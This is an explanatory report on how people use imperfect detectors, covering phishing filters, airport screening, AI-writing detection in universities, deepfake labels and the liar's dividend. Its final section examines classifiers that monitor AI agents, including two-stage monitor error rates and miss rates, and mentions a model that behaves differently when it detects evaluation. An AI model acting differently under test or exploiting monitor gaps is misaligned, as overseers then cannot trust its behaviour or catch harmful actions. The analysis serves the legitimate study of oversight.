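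People also underuse accurate phishing detectors. *It's not just about accuracy* (Schuetz, Steelman and Syler, 2022) found that people relied too little on a detector even when it was 100% accurate. Greater accuracy increased their trust, but they still distrusted the tool because they didn't know how it worked and because of the number of predictions it made. Walton College's summary of the research, *Phishing for Billions When Accuracy Isn't Enough*, reports that 97% of users relied only partly on a tool described as 100% accurate, and that frequent warnings increased trust in an accurate tool but made people more sceptical of an inaccurate one.

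Ignoring a perfect tool was a mistake in the experiment, but people outside it have good reason to doubt a claim that a detector is 100% accurate. Workado's advertised 98.3%, for example, came from tests on a different kind of text. When someone overrules a correct warning, an observer may be unable to tell whether they doubted the advertised figure or were overconfident in their own judgement.

### Airport screeners who ignored true alarms

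Professionals can also respond badly to false alarms. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss security-research centre, describes an experiment in which 122 airport screeners searched X-ray images of cabin bags. Software drew a red frame around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag contained a threat. The researchers simulated three versions of the software.

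| Software | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Share of flags that were correct | Share of flags that screeners obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Standard, but active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

In the last two columns, the share of flags that screeners obeyed is almost identical to the share that were correct. This match is not by itself evidence of poor judgement, because a perfect screener would also obey exactly 30% of flags if 30% were correct. CASRA found that screeners obeyed correct flags more often than false ones, so they were not obeying flags at random.

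With the standard software, screeners overruled about half the correct flags on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like harmless organic material. They were more likely to accept its flags on complete bombs, which their training had taught them to recognise. False alarms therefore did the most damage with bare explosives, where screeners most needed the software's help.

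A later experiment lets us judge whether this distrust was excessive. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) analysed results from 98 screeners who searched for bombs, guns and knives inside electronic devices. Each screener saw 384 images, 16 of which contained bombs. The software flagged 12 of the bomb images and 34 harmless ones, so 26% of its flags were correct. When the devices were inside bags, screeners acted on 46% of the correct flags and 8% of the false ones.

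On average, each screener cleared about 6.5 flagged bags with bombs and 31 without, so about 17% of the flagged bags they cleared contained a bomb. Clearing such bags makes sense only if missing a bomb is less than about five times as bad as searching a harmless bag. The screeners clearly dismissed too many flags, at least in a test with this many bombs. The software alone would have caught 75% of the bombs, but screeners using it caught only about 40%.

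Explosives are rarer at real checkpoints than in the experiment. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of the images screeners see contain explosives, and those are simulated ones that airports add. At that base rate, only 4% to 8% of the standard software's flags would be correct, so screeners would have even more reason to distrust it.

If fewer than half of the flags are correct, CASRA recommends sending every flagged bag for a further search instead of letting the screener decide. Airports could do this without extra staff if the software flagged about 5% of bags, but flagging 20% would be impractical. A lower false-positive rate would therefore help even if screeners' attitudes stayed the same, because airports would no longer need screeners to decide which flagged bags to search.

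### Intrusion alerts and the effect of arithmetic

More false alarms can make people's decisions look worse even when their judgement hasn't changed. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), volunteers recruited at a university acted as junior security analysts. Each judged 50 alerts about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and passed any that looked like attacks to a senior analyst. For one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and for the other, 86% were. These percentages are false-alarm ratios, although the paper calls them false alarm rates.

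| Median result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alerts that were attacks | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The mix of alerts explains most of the fall from 80% to 33%. If the analysts in the first group passed on 83% of attacks, and 80% of the alerts they passed on were correct, they also passed on about 21% of the false alerts. With the same error rates, about 39% of the second group's passed-on alerts would have been correct, which is between that group's median of 33% and its mean of 42%. Both groups also made about the same share of correct decisions, 75% and 76% on average.

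The experiment therefore provides little evidence of a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to true alarms after false ones. The average share of attacks passed on fell from 78% to 69%, but with about 25 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also wasn't a strong test of the effect, because the volunteers got no feedback and finished within an hour.

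People took an average of 21.4 seconds per alert when most were false, compared with 15.6 seconds when half were, a difference that is harder to explain by the mix of true and false alerts alone. The experiment understates the total extra work because both groups saw the same number of alerts, whereas more false alarms usually mean more alerts. Time spent per true attack rose from about 31 seconds to about 153 seconds. With the same staff, a security team would have to check each alert less carefully or leave some unchecked, even if everyone still took alarms seriously.

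### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so they offer a test outside the laboratory of the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. The evidence is mixed, but two studies support the effect. In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

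In a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found that a county's false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings did not predict whether its residents took protective action. People who thought more of the warnings were false were more likely to take shelter, which is the opposite of what a simple cry-wolf effect predicts.

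None of these researchers could assign counties to different numbers of false alarms, and counties differ in other ways that affect safety, such as how many people live in mobile homes. They also measured different outcomes. Deaths depend on much more than whether people respond to warnings, and survey answers may not match what people do in a storm. People may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. A forecaster may count a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area, while a resident who saw violent winds may think the warning was justified.

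Taking shelter can be sensible even when three in four tornado warnings are false. A 25% chance of a tornado justifies sheltering if being caught outside is more than three times as bad as a wasted trip to the basement. People who understand this have no reason to ignore warnings just because most have been false. They can also check a tornado warning by looking at the sky or turning on the television, but they seldom have such a good way to check a suspicious email.

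### What people say they trust

People's opinions of a warning system can be a poor guide to how they use it. Trainor's team and Lim's team both found that people's estimates of the local false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual one. In Trainor's study, people's protective action depended on the actual ratio but not on their estimates of it.

Huegli and colleagues also asked the airport screeners to rate how trustworthy the software was. Among the 59 who answered, the ratings had no significant correlation with compliance (−0.11) or reliance (0.14), although the sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found a similar gap between opinions and behaviour. False alarms affected people's reliance even though they should have been irrelevant to it, but the irrelevant kind of error had no significant effect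 on people's subjective estimates.

In the phishing experiment with 510 people, stated trust and agreement with the detector followed similar patterns. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Huegli and colleagues, because they compared individuals who used the same software, while the phishing experiment compared the average trust of groups that used different detectors. A better detector can raise both average trust and average agreement even if, among people who use the same detector, those who trust it more don't follow it more. A company that surveys its customers might therefore learn that an update increased their trust in its detector, without learning which customers ignore its warnings.

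### Why people miss rare targets

A detector that raises no alarm can make a person less likely to notice what it missed. In the airport experiment with hidden bombs, screeners missed 60% of the unflagged bombs when the devices were in separate trays and 82% when they were inside bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to excessive trust in the software. But screeners also clear a bag when they look carefully and see nothing, so the figures include bombs that were too hard to recognise.

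Bombs were also very rare among the unflagged images. The software had flagged 12 of the 16 bombs, which left four in 338 unflagged images, or 1.2%. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, with or without a detector, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in which people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that people were pressing the "no target" key too quickly out of habit. In 2007 they let people correct their previous answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. But Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches, including searches of simulated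 baggage, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct themselves.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported adding known cancer cases to the mammograms that radiologists read in their normal work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

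Not all of these extra misses are mistakes, because the cost rule requires stronger evidence when a target is rarer. Someone who wants to avoid unnecessary searches will let more doubtful cases through. But this doesn't justify searching less carefully, and avoiding unnecessary searches matters less when a miss could kill someone.

There is some evidence of the same effect with phishing. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, a 2018 study by Sawyer and Hancock found that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails became rarer, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. In real inboxes, the harmless share is even higher. In the invented inbox, the banner detector misses two phishing messages a year among nearly 19,000 unflagged emails. Examining every unflagged email as carefully as a suspicious one would waste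 a great deal of time, so it is mostly reasonable to rely on the detector, even though this leaves the user poorly prepared for the two messages it misses.

Practice with more frequent targets may help. The same paper describes a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people learned to judge intrusion alerts, then took a test where 32% of the alerts were real attacks. People who had trained on alerts that were 52% real attacks caught more attacks in the test and made fewer false alarms than people who had trained on alerts that were 12% real attacks. Airports also use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, partly so that screeners see targets more often. Employers do something similar when they send staff simulated phishing emails.

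### Judging content with a detector's advice

People who use a deepfake detector usually make the final decision themselves. In an early experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, described in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who knew they were looking for deepfakes were right 66% of the time by themselves and 73% with a detection model's help. The paper reports that the leading model alone was right 65% of the time. In the paper's own survey, people who didn't know to look for deepfakes were right only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

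Advice can help because people and models are fooled by different features, according to *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021). But wrong advice lowers people's accuracy. To benefit without being misled, people would have to recognise when their own judgement is unreliable, which is difficult with deepfakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research in which people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

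General tips for spotting fakes may only shift a person's threshold for calling something fake. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), people who read such tips without reminders recognised 62% of fake faces and 66% of real ones. Those who also got reminders recognised 69% of fakes but only 60% of real faces, so they were no more accurate overall. Advice about a particular item can provide new evidence. *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (Saka, Vakali and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of advice on 489 people. Advice about features of the specific email worked better than generic tips, but errors in that advice could make people less accurate.

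*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It combines ten datasets covering more than 41,000 human decisions, including Groh's deepfake judgements, medical diagnoses and judgements of news headlines. The AI advice was right in 77% of cases and differed from the person's own judgement in about a third. When it differed, people usually kept their original answer, switching 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

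Out of every 100 cases, the AI contradicted the person correctly in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. The table applies the reported percentages to those 34 disagreements.

| How the person resolves the disagreement | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 13 |
| Decides after seeing the AI's advice | About 17 or 18 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 21 |
| Asks a second person who hasn't seen the advice | About 21 |

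People gained from the advice, but on average they would have gained more by always accepting it. They switched too seldom and didn't reliably tell good advice from bad. When the advice contradicted them, they were only 1.7 times as likely to change their minds if it was correct as if it was wrong. Explanations didn't reliably solve this. In the dataset from expert dermatologists, for example, advice with an explanation was no more useful than advice without one.

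Berger and colleagues recommend asking a second person to break the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points when the data were pooled. It requires a second judgement in 22% to 49% of cases. By the averages in the table, it does about as well as accepting the AI's answer every time, so its main benefit may be that a human still makes or confirms each decision. It works badly when people can barely do the task. In one dataset, people detected deceptive hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, and the tie-break did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons.

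These results also depend on how common the targets are. Always accepting the AI's answer beat human judgement because the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. For a tool with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, only 8% of flags are right when one item in 1,000 is a target. If someone has already examined an item and judged it genuine, the flag is usually even less likely to be right. The reluctance to switch that made people less accurate in these datasets would then keep them from accepting many false alarms.

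## What false flags do to the people flagged and to trust in genuine content

A false flag on an essay harms the writer only when someone acts on it. False flags can also make people doubt genuine recordings and photographs. The extent of the harm depends on what other evidence people consider and who has to prove what.

### From a score to a misconduct finding

A New York court case shows how a detector's score can become a finding of misconduct. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University who has autism, submitted a history essay after working on it with a tutor from a university support programme. The professor gave it a zero after Turnitin's detector returned a score of 100%. According to Newsday, the professor also thought the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. The professor reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing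 program with AI features. Newby said the help with grammar had come from a tutor.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance that AI wrote it. The university's academic integrity officer still found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. The next day the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

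In January 2026 the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The judge found that the professor's email had undermined the accusation, that Newby had been denied an adviser of his choice, and that the officer had ignored the two contrary results. The judge also found the appeal meaningless because the same officer had heard it. The ruling did not decide who wrote the essay, because a court in such a case considers only whether the university acted rationally and followed its own rules. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs.

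Adelphi's rules required a "preponderance" of the relevant information, so misconduct had to be more likely than not. The ignored results could have mattered under that standard. In an invented example, AI wrote 10% of the essays in a course, and a flag from the first detector raises the probability that a given essay is AI-written to 91%. The other two detectors each miss a quarter of AI essays and rarely flag human ones. If their errors are independent, two clean results lower the probability to 38%, which is below the standard. If the two detectors always agree, the probability only falls to 71%, which still meets it. Two clean results would be much weaker evidence if a family had tried ten detectors and reported only the favourable ones.

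### Who has to prove what

In England and Wales, students can take complaints to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). One case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* involved an autistic student whose university gave their essay a mark of zero. The university's panel read the detector's report and compared the essay with the student's other work, but it did not properly consider the student's planning notes and did not share some of the comparison evidence. The OIA upheld the complaint, and when the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

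The student also pointed out that the software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as genuine. That made the second flag weaker evidence of cheating.

According to the OIA's *Casework note*, the university has to prove the accusation on the balance of probabilities, and the student does not have to disprove it. The OIA expects universities to give students the detector's report, ask for notes and drafts, and explain their decisions. It also asks them to consider whether a disability or writing in a second language might have biased their suspicions.

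Other kinds of evidence can mislead too. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a non-native English-speaking student who mentioned looking up synonyms on Google. The misconduct panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. In another OIA case, an international student did badly in an oral examination about their coursework and said the long delay since submission had affected their memory. The OIA upheld the complaint.

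Fabricated references are usually stronger evidence than a detector score, but they can have an innocent explanation. One postgraduate whose essay contained such references said they had recorded the sources incorrectly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university agreed to reconsider after the OIA questioned its reasoning. The OIA rejected a complaint from another student, who had admitted using AI in an oral examination and had not declared it. A Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal from a master's programme in a case involving fabricated references (Ali, 2026, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*).

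These cases can't show how often universities punish honest students. The OIA says it receives few complaints about AI, and students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light.

### What universities do now

In 2023 Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector, which Turnitin said had a false-positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We’re Disabling Turnitin’s AI Detector* (2023) applied that rate to the 75,000 papers the university had submitted to Turnitin in 2022, and estimated that the detector could have wrongly flagged around 750. The calculation is reasonable because students wrote almost all of those papers before ChatGPT came out. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had not explained how the detector worked.

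Washington State University cancelled its contract for the detector in February 2026 after a similar calculation. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, estimated that a 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assessments analysed in one term. This is a slight overestimate, because the rate applies only to human-written work. If AI wrote 10% of the assessments and the detector caught 90% of those, there would be about 1,340 false flags and 13,400 correct ones. Most flags would then be correct, but a university could still decide that 1,340 false ones a term were too many.

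The base rate has probably risen since Vanderbilt's decision. Turnitin (2026) reported that its detector rated about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 as more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% in 2023. Those are flag rates from two versions of the software, so the true increase could be different. More AI use makes the average flag more likely to be correct, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a false flag for a student who writes without AI.

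Davis also reports that 33% of Washington State's hearings about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended with a finding of "not responsible" because a detector's result was the only evidence. Instructors therefore often brought cases that the university's own boards considered unproven, though that doesn't mean a third of the accused students were innocent.

University policies differ widely. The University of Glasgow doesn't use AI detectors and tells staff not to upload student work to them, while the University of Southern Mississippi says the score can't stand alone as evidence. Newcastle and Westminster have followed Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts, according to *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026). But false flags aren't always the reason. UCL is reviewing its use of Turnitin because of concerns about AI training (*UCL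 rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) attributes its decision to new contract terms.

Without a detector, instructors have to rely on their own suspicions, which also produce false positives. Cherwell (2026), Oxford's student newspaper, described internal guidance that lists em-dashes, Americanisms and highly polished text among the possible signs of AI use, with a warning that they may not be definite proof. Davis cites research in which even experts wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts, and few universities know the equivalent figure for their own staff.

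### The case for keeping detectors

*A brief update* explains why Mills, a writing instructor at the College of Marin in California, started using a detector after opposing them for two years. A student had repeatedly submitted work that was clearly not their own, along with a document history that showed it being typed. The student admitted using AI only after learning that an appeal would involve detection software. Mills now uses Turnitin partly as a deterrent in online courses, where supervising writing is difficult. When it flags an essay, Mills talks with the student, and gives the benefit of the doubt to those who can discuss the essay and show how they wrote it.

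This policy still has drawbacks. In autumn 2025 Mills saw many more flags than before, and often apologised to students after meeting them. In an anonymous survey at the end of term, no student opposed detection, though Mills acknowledges that some may not have trusted the survey's anonymity. A conversation with a sympathetic instructor is also much less harmful than a formal charge.

Hao compares banning detectors to banning cars because of accidents, and argues instead for safety rules that institutions agree on, so that students don't depend on each instructor's judgement. The comparison is weaker for essays than for supervised tests, where examiners can measure a detector's errors on the same questions and record how each person writes.

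### Writing for a detector

Students who expect a check may change how they work even if they are never flagged. A YouGov poll commissioned by Studiosity, a student support company, found that three quarters of UK students who use AI feel stressed about being wrongly flagged (Times Higher Education, *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students*, 2026). Some of those students may also have worried about being correctly flagged.

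Some students keep drafts or record their screens to defend themselves later. These records can help an honest student a great deal, and might have helped the postgraduate with the incorrect references. But Mills's student shows that a typing history can be faked by copying out AI text by hand or using software that types it automatically. Hao suggests looking at pauses and revisions, which tend to differ when someone copies a finished text.

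Others say they simplify their vocabulary or leave mistakes in. There is little evidence that this works, and it could backfire, since simpler prose is often more predictable. Humanizers are even riskier for an honest student, because a flag on the rewritten essay might be correct although the student wrote the original.

Fear of suspicion also affects academics. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that universities have no consensus on acceptable AI help, which discourages many staff from disclosing that they use AI. People who expect disclosure to be held against them have a reason to hide even permitted help.

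In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces with a chatbot available, and warned 12 of them that a detector would analyse their text. Another 251 people then compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which was "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

The warning did not clearly reduce copying from the chatbot. Tabach scored the overlap between each text and the chatbot's replies from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.953 for warned writers and 0.978 for the others. The two groups also scored similarly on measures of style, such as sentence length and use of contractions. Warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece, but the groups were too small to test that difference properly.

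Even the 54% is uncertain. Tabach's significance test treated all 1,999 comparisons as independent, although they involved only 41 texts. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and without that person's two texts the figure falls to about 52%, which would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The writers also faced no penalty for being flagged, so students with a grade at stake might react more strongly.

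Evidence from plagiarism checks suggests that penalties help reduce plagiarism. Tabach cites a study in which plagiarism among medical students fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced detection software and penalties together. In a study in Botswana, plagiarism fell less, from 20.5% to 16.2%, after a warning about Turnitin. These results may not carry over to AI detection, because students know how to avoid copying a source but may not know how to avoid sounding like AI.

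### Readiness to accuse

Detectors can also make people more willing to accuse others. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and colleagues asked more than 2,000 people to judge whether written statements about someone's weekend plans were true. Participants knew that half the statements were false, but without a detector's help they called only 19% of all the statements lies.

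Some participants automatically saw the verdict of an algorithm that was right about two thirds of the time. More than 40% of them made an accusation when it labelled a statement false, compared with 13% when it labelled a statement true. Other participants could choose whether to see the verdict, and about a third did. Of those who chose to see it, 84% made an accusation when the algorithm labelled the statement false.

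The people who asked for the verdict were not more inclined to accuse in general. The researchers established this with another group that could ask for a verdict but never received one. An instructor who decides to run an essay through a detector is also asking for a verdict, and may be more likely to act on a flag than someone who receives it automatically.

Following this algorithm made sense in the experiment, because half the statements were lies and about two thirds of those it flagged were lies. If only 5% of the statements had been lies and its error rates had stayed the same, about 9% of those it flagged would have been lies. The experiment did not test whether people would become more cautious in that case. Accusing a student also differs from judging a stranger's weekend plans, because the accuser may have to defend the decision.

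### Doubting real voices

People may also be growing more suspicious of genuine recordings. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 study in which website visitors listened to clips and guessed whether each was real or fake. The new version had 1,768 participants and fakes from 138 systems, up from 472 participants and 13 systems.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips judged correctly | 72.7% | 64.1% |
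| Fake clips judged correctly | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |

Between 2021 and 2026, listeners' accuracy on real speech fell by 8.6 percentage points, while their accuracy on fakes hardly changed. A listener's verdict of "fake" therefore became weaker evidence. It multiplied the odds that a clip was fake by about 2.7 in 2021 and 2.0 in 2026.

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical but no worse at hearing signs of synthesis. The second claim is doubtful. If listeners had only become more willing to say "fake", they should also have caught more fakes, roughly 80% by a standard model of such judgements. Their accuracy on fakes instead stayed flat, which suggests that real and fake clips also became harder to tell apart. The newer fakes are a likely reason, since listeners caught only 61.3% of those from commercial services.

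The study doesn't show that detectors caused the change, because the researchers did not vary people's exposure to them. Participants saw a detector's verdict after each answer, but that was true in both years. News about voice-cloning scams or experience with better fakes could have made people more suspicious. The real clips also came from different collections, so some may have sounded less natural. Participants chose to play, and half the clips they heard were fake, so the figures may not apply to ordinary phone calls.

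### Wrong labels and missing labels

In May 2024 Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to images on its social networks when the files contained standard signals of AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. One was the former White House photographer Pete Souza, who found it on his decades-old picture of a basketball game. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu on images that AI had only edited. An AI editing tool can leave a signal on a photograph of a real event, so the label could be misleading even when the signal was accurate.

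A wrong label can reduce belief in accurate content. In a 2024 study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Readers judged headlines labelled as AI-generated to be less accurate, even when the headlines were true and written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

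Labelling text as AI-written doesn't always make it less persuasive. In a 2025 study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments, which moved their opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Labelling the arguments as AI-written made no significant difference to that effect. People can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, but they usually have to trust the source of a news report.

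Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, also found that labelling speech as coming from a trusted source had no significant overall effect on how accurately people marked the synthetic parts of recordings. But the study had only 47 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

When some content has a label, people may assume the rest is genuine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed this in 2020 with fact-checking labels. Without any labels, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When the researchers labelled some of them false, the figure fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for the unlabelled false ones.

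In a 2025 survey of more than 1,300 people in the US and EU, Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI-generated images made both true and false claims less believable. False claims illustrated with real, unlabelled photographs became more believable. A missing label doesn't indicate whether a caption is true, since someone can put a false caption on a real photograph.

### The liar's dividend

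If people know that recordings can be faked, someone caught on a real one can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". The Ghanaian candidate who dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake was trying to use this advantage.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. People read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a written report misinformation increased support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. The claim was largely ineffective against video, and it didn't reduce general trust in the media. The researchers collected most of their data before convincing AI video became common, so the result for video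 may no longer hold.

In two survey experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that general warnings about deepfakes did not help people recognise manipulated political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones.

A detector's false flag on a real video could make a politician's false denial more convincing, because the flag looks like independent evidence. Such flags are also easy to get. In the 2025 test of political deepfakes, AI or Not flagged 19 of 32 real videos and Hive flagged three. If their errors were independent, a politician who ran a real video through both would have a 63% chance of getting at least one flag. The survey experiments tested denials alone, so they don't measure how many more people a flag would persuade.

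### Which errors the safeguards reduce

The safeguards that universities use mostly reduce false accusations, and some of them let more AI-written work through.

| Safeguard | False accusations | Undetected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring other evidence | Fewer | More |
| Disclosing error rates | Fewer, if people use them correctly | Little direct effect |
| Appeal to a new decision-maker | Fewer, for students who appeal | Slightly more |
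| Supervised writing | Fewer | Less |

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags nine written by humans. The university then interviews all 99 students and charges only those who can't explain their work. If 80% of the students who used AI fail the interview and 10% of the honest ones do, it charges 72 students correctly and about one wrongly. Compared with charging every flagged student, this raises the share of correct charges from 91% to 99%, but it also raises the number of students who used AI and aren't charged from 10 to 28. An interview held months later, or one that frightens a student who struggles with spoken English, would protect fewer honest students.

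Disclosing the false-positive rate doesn't prevent false flags, and it helps only if the decision-maker also knows roughly how common AI use is and can combine the two numbers, which most people find difficult. Mills wants independent tests after every update, because companies keep changing their detectors and published studies fall behind. Students also need to see the detector's result. Davis notes that Turnitin shows its AI report to instructors but not to students, who therefore can't raise a problem before the instructor sees it.

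Much of the harm happens before a student can appeal. If half of wrongly punished students appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 60% of the wrong findings remain. A University of Houston-Downtown student overturned an F on appeal in 2026, but many students may lack the time or confidence to try. Appeals also work badly if the second decision-maker repeats the first one's mistakes, which is very likely when they are the same person.

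Supervised writing can reduce both errors because instructors know who wrote the work. It is harder to arrange in online courses and unsuitable for long research papers.

In the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, marking true headlines as verified removed the extra trust in unlabelled false ones. Labels confirming that photographs and recordings are genuine could have a similar effect, and a signed record from a camera could support such a label. But most genuine photographs online have no such record, and viewers who got used to seeing one might start to doubt photographs without it.

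## What this means for monitoring AI systems

AI companies run similar detectors on their own products. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, checks what a user asks for or what an AI agent is about to do, and flags anything that looks harmful. A person or another model may then review the flag. Usually only a tiny fraction of sessions are harmful, so most flags can be wrong even when the classifier is accurate.

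The comparison with consumer tools is only approximate. An instructor might check 40 essays, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks every request to its Fable models. Anthropic says its checks for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also cover files, web search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

Reviewers can also see more than an instructor who has only a finished essay, since the developer may have the whole conversation and a log of the agent's actions. Extra context can improve a classifier or make it worse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a classifier that read questions and answers together let through fewer than half as many attacks as separate classifiers had. But in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier did worse when it also read the agent's messages and the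 results of its actions.

The base rate is also harder to estimate, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's safety report on a model that showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

### A two-stage example

Suppose a company monitors one million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A fast first stage catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage checks only the flagged sessions, and keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

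| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second | About 86 | About 200 | 30% |

If a person needs ten minutes to review a session, the second stage cuts the work from about 1,680 hours to 48. It also raises the number of harmful sessions missed from five to about 14.

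The 2% is the optimistic part. It has to hold for harmless sessions that the first stage wrongly flagged, and those are unusual. They might include a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons. A second stage that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary sessions will probably flag far more of these. The earlier formula for two correlated detectors assumed equal false-positive rates. With different rates, f₁ and f₂, the share of harmless sessions that both stages flag is

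f₁f₂ + ρ × √[f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)]

With ρ = 0.1, the second stage keeps 16% of the first stage's false flags instead of 2%.

| False flags that the second stage keeps | False flags left | Share of remaining flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 200 | 30% |
| 16% (ρ = 0.1) | 1,593 | 5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Correlation on the harmful sessions helps a little, because the second stage then throws out fewer of the ones the first stage caught, but here that could keep at most four or five more of them. To predict the workload, a developer should test the second stage on sessions that the first stage flagged, because its error rate on ordinary traffic could be badly misleading.

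Anthropic has published figures for a real system of this kind. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on a user's computer. By default it used to ask permission first, but in auto mode a two-stage classifier decides instead.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage kept about 5% of the first stage's false flags. Both stages read the same input apart from a final instruction, so they probably share some errors. We can't calculate how correlated their errors are without knowing how often the second stage would wrongly flag actions by itself.

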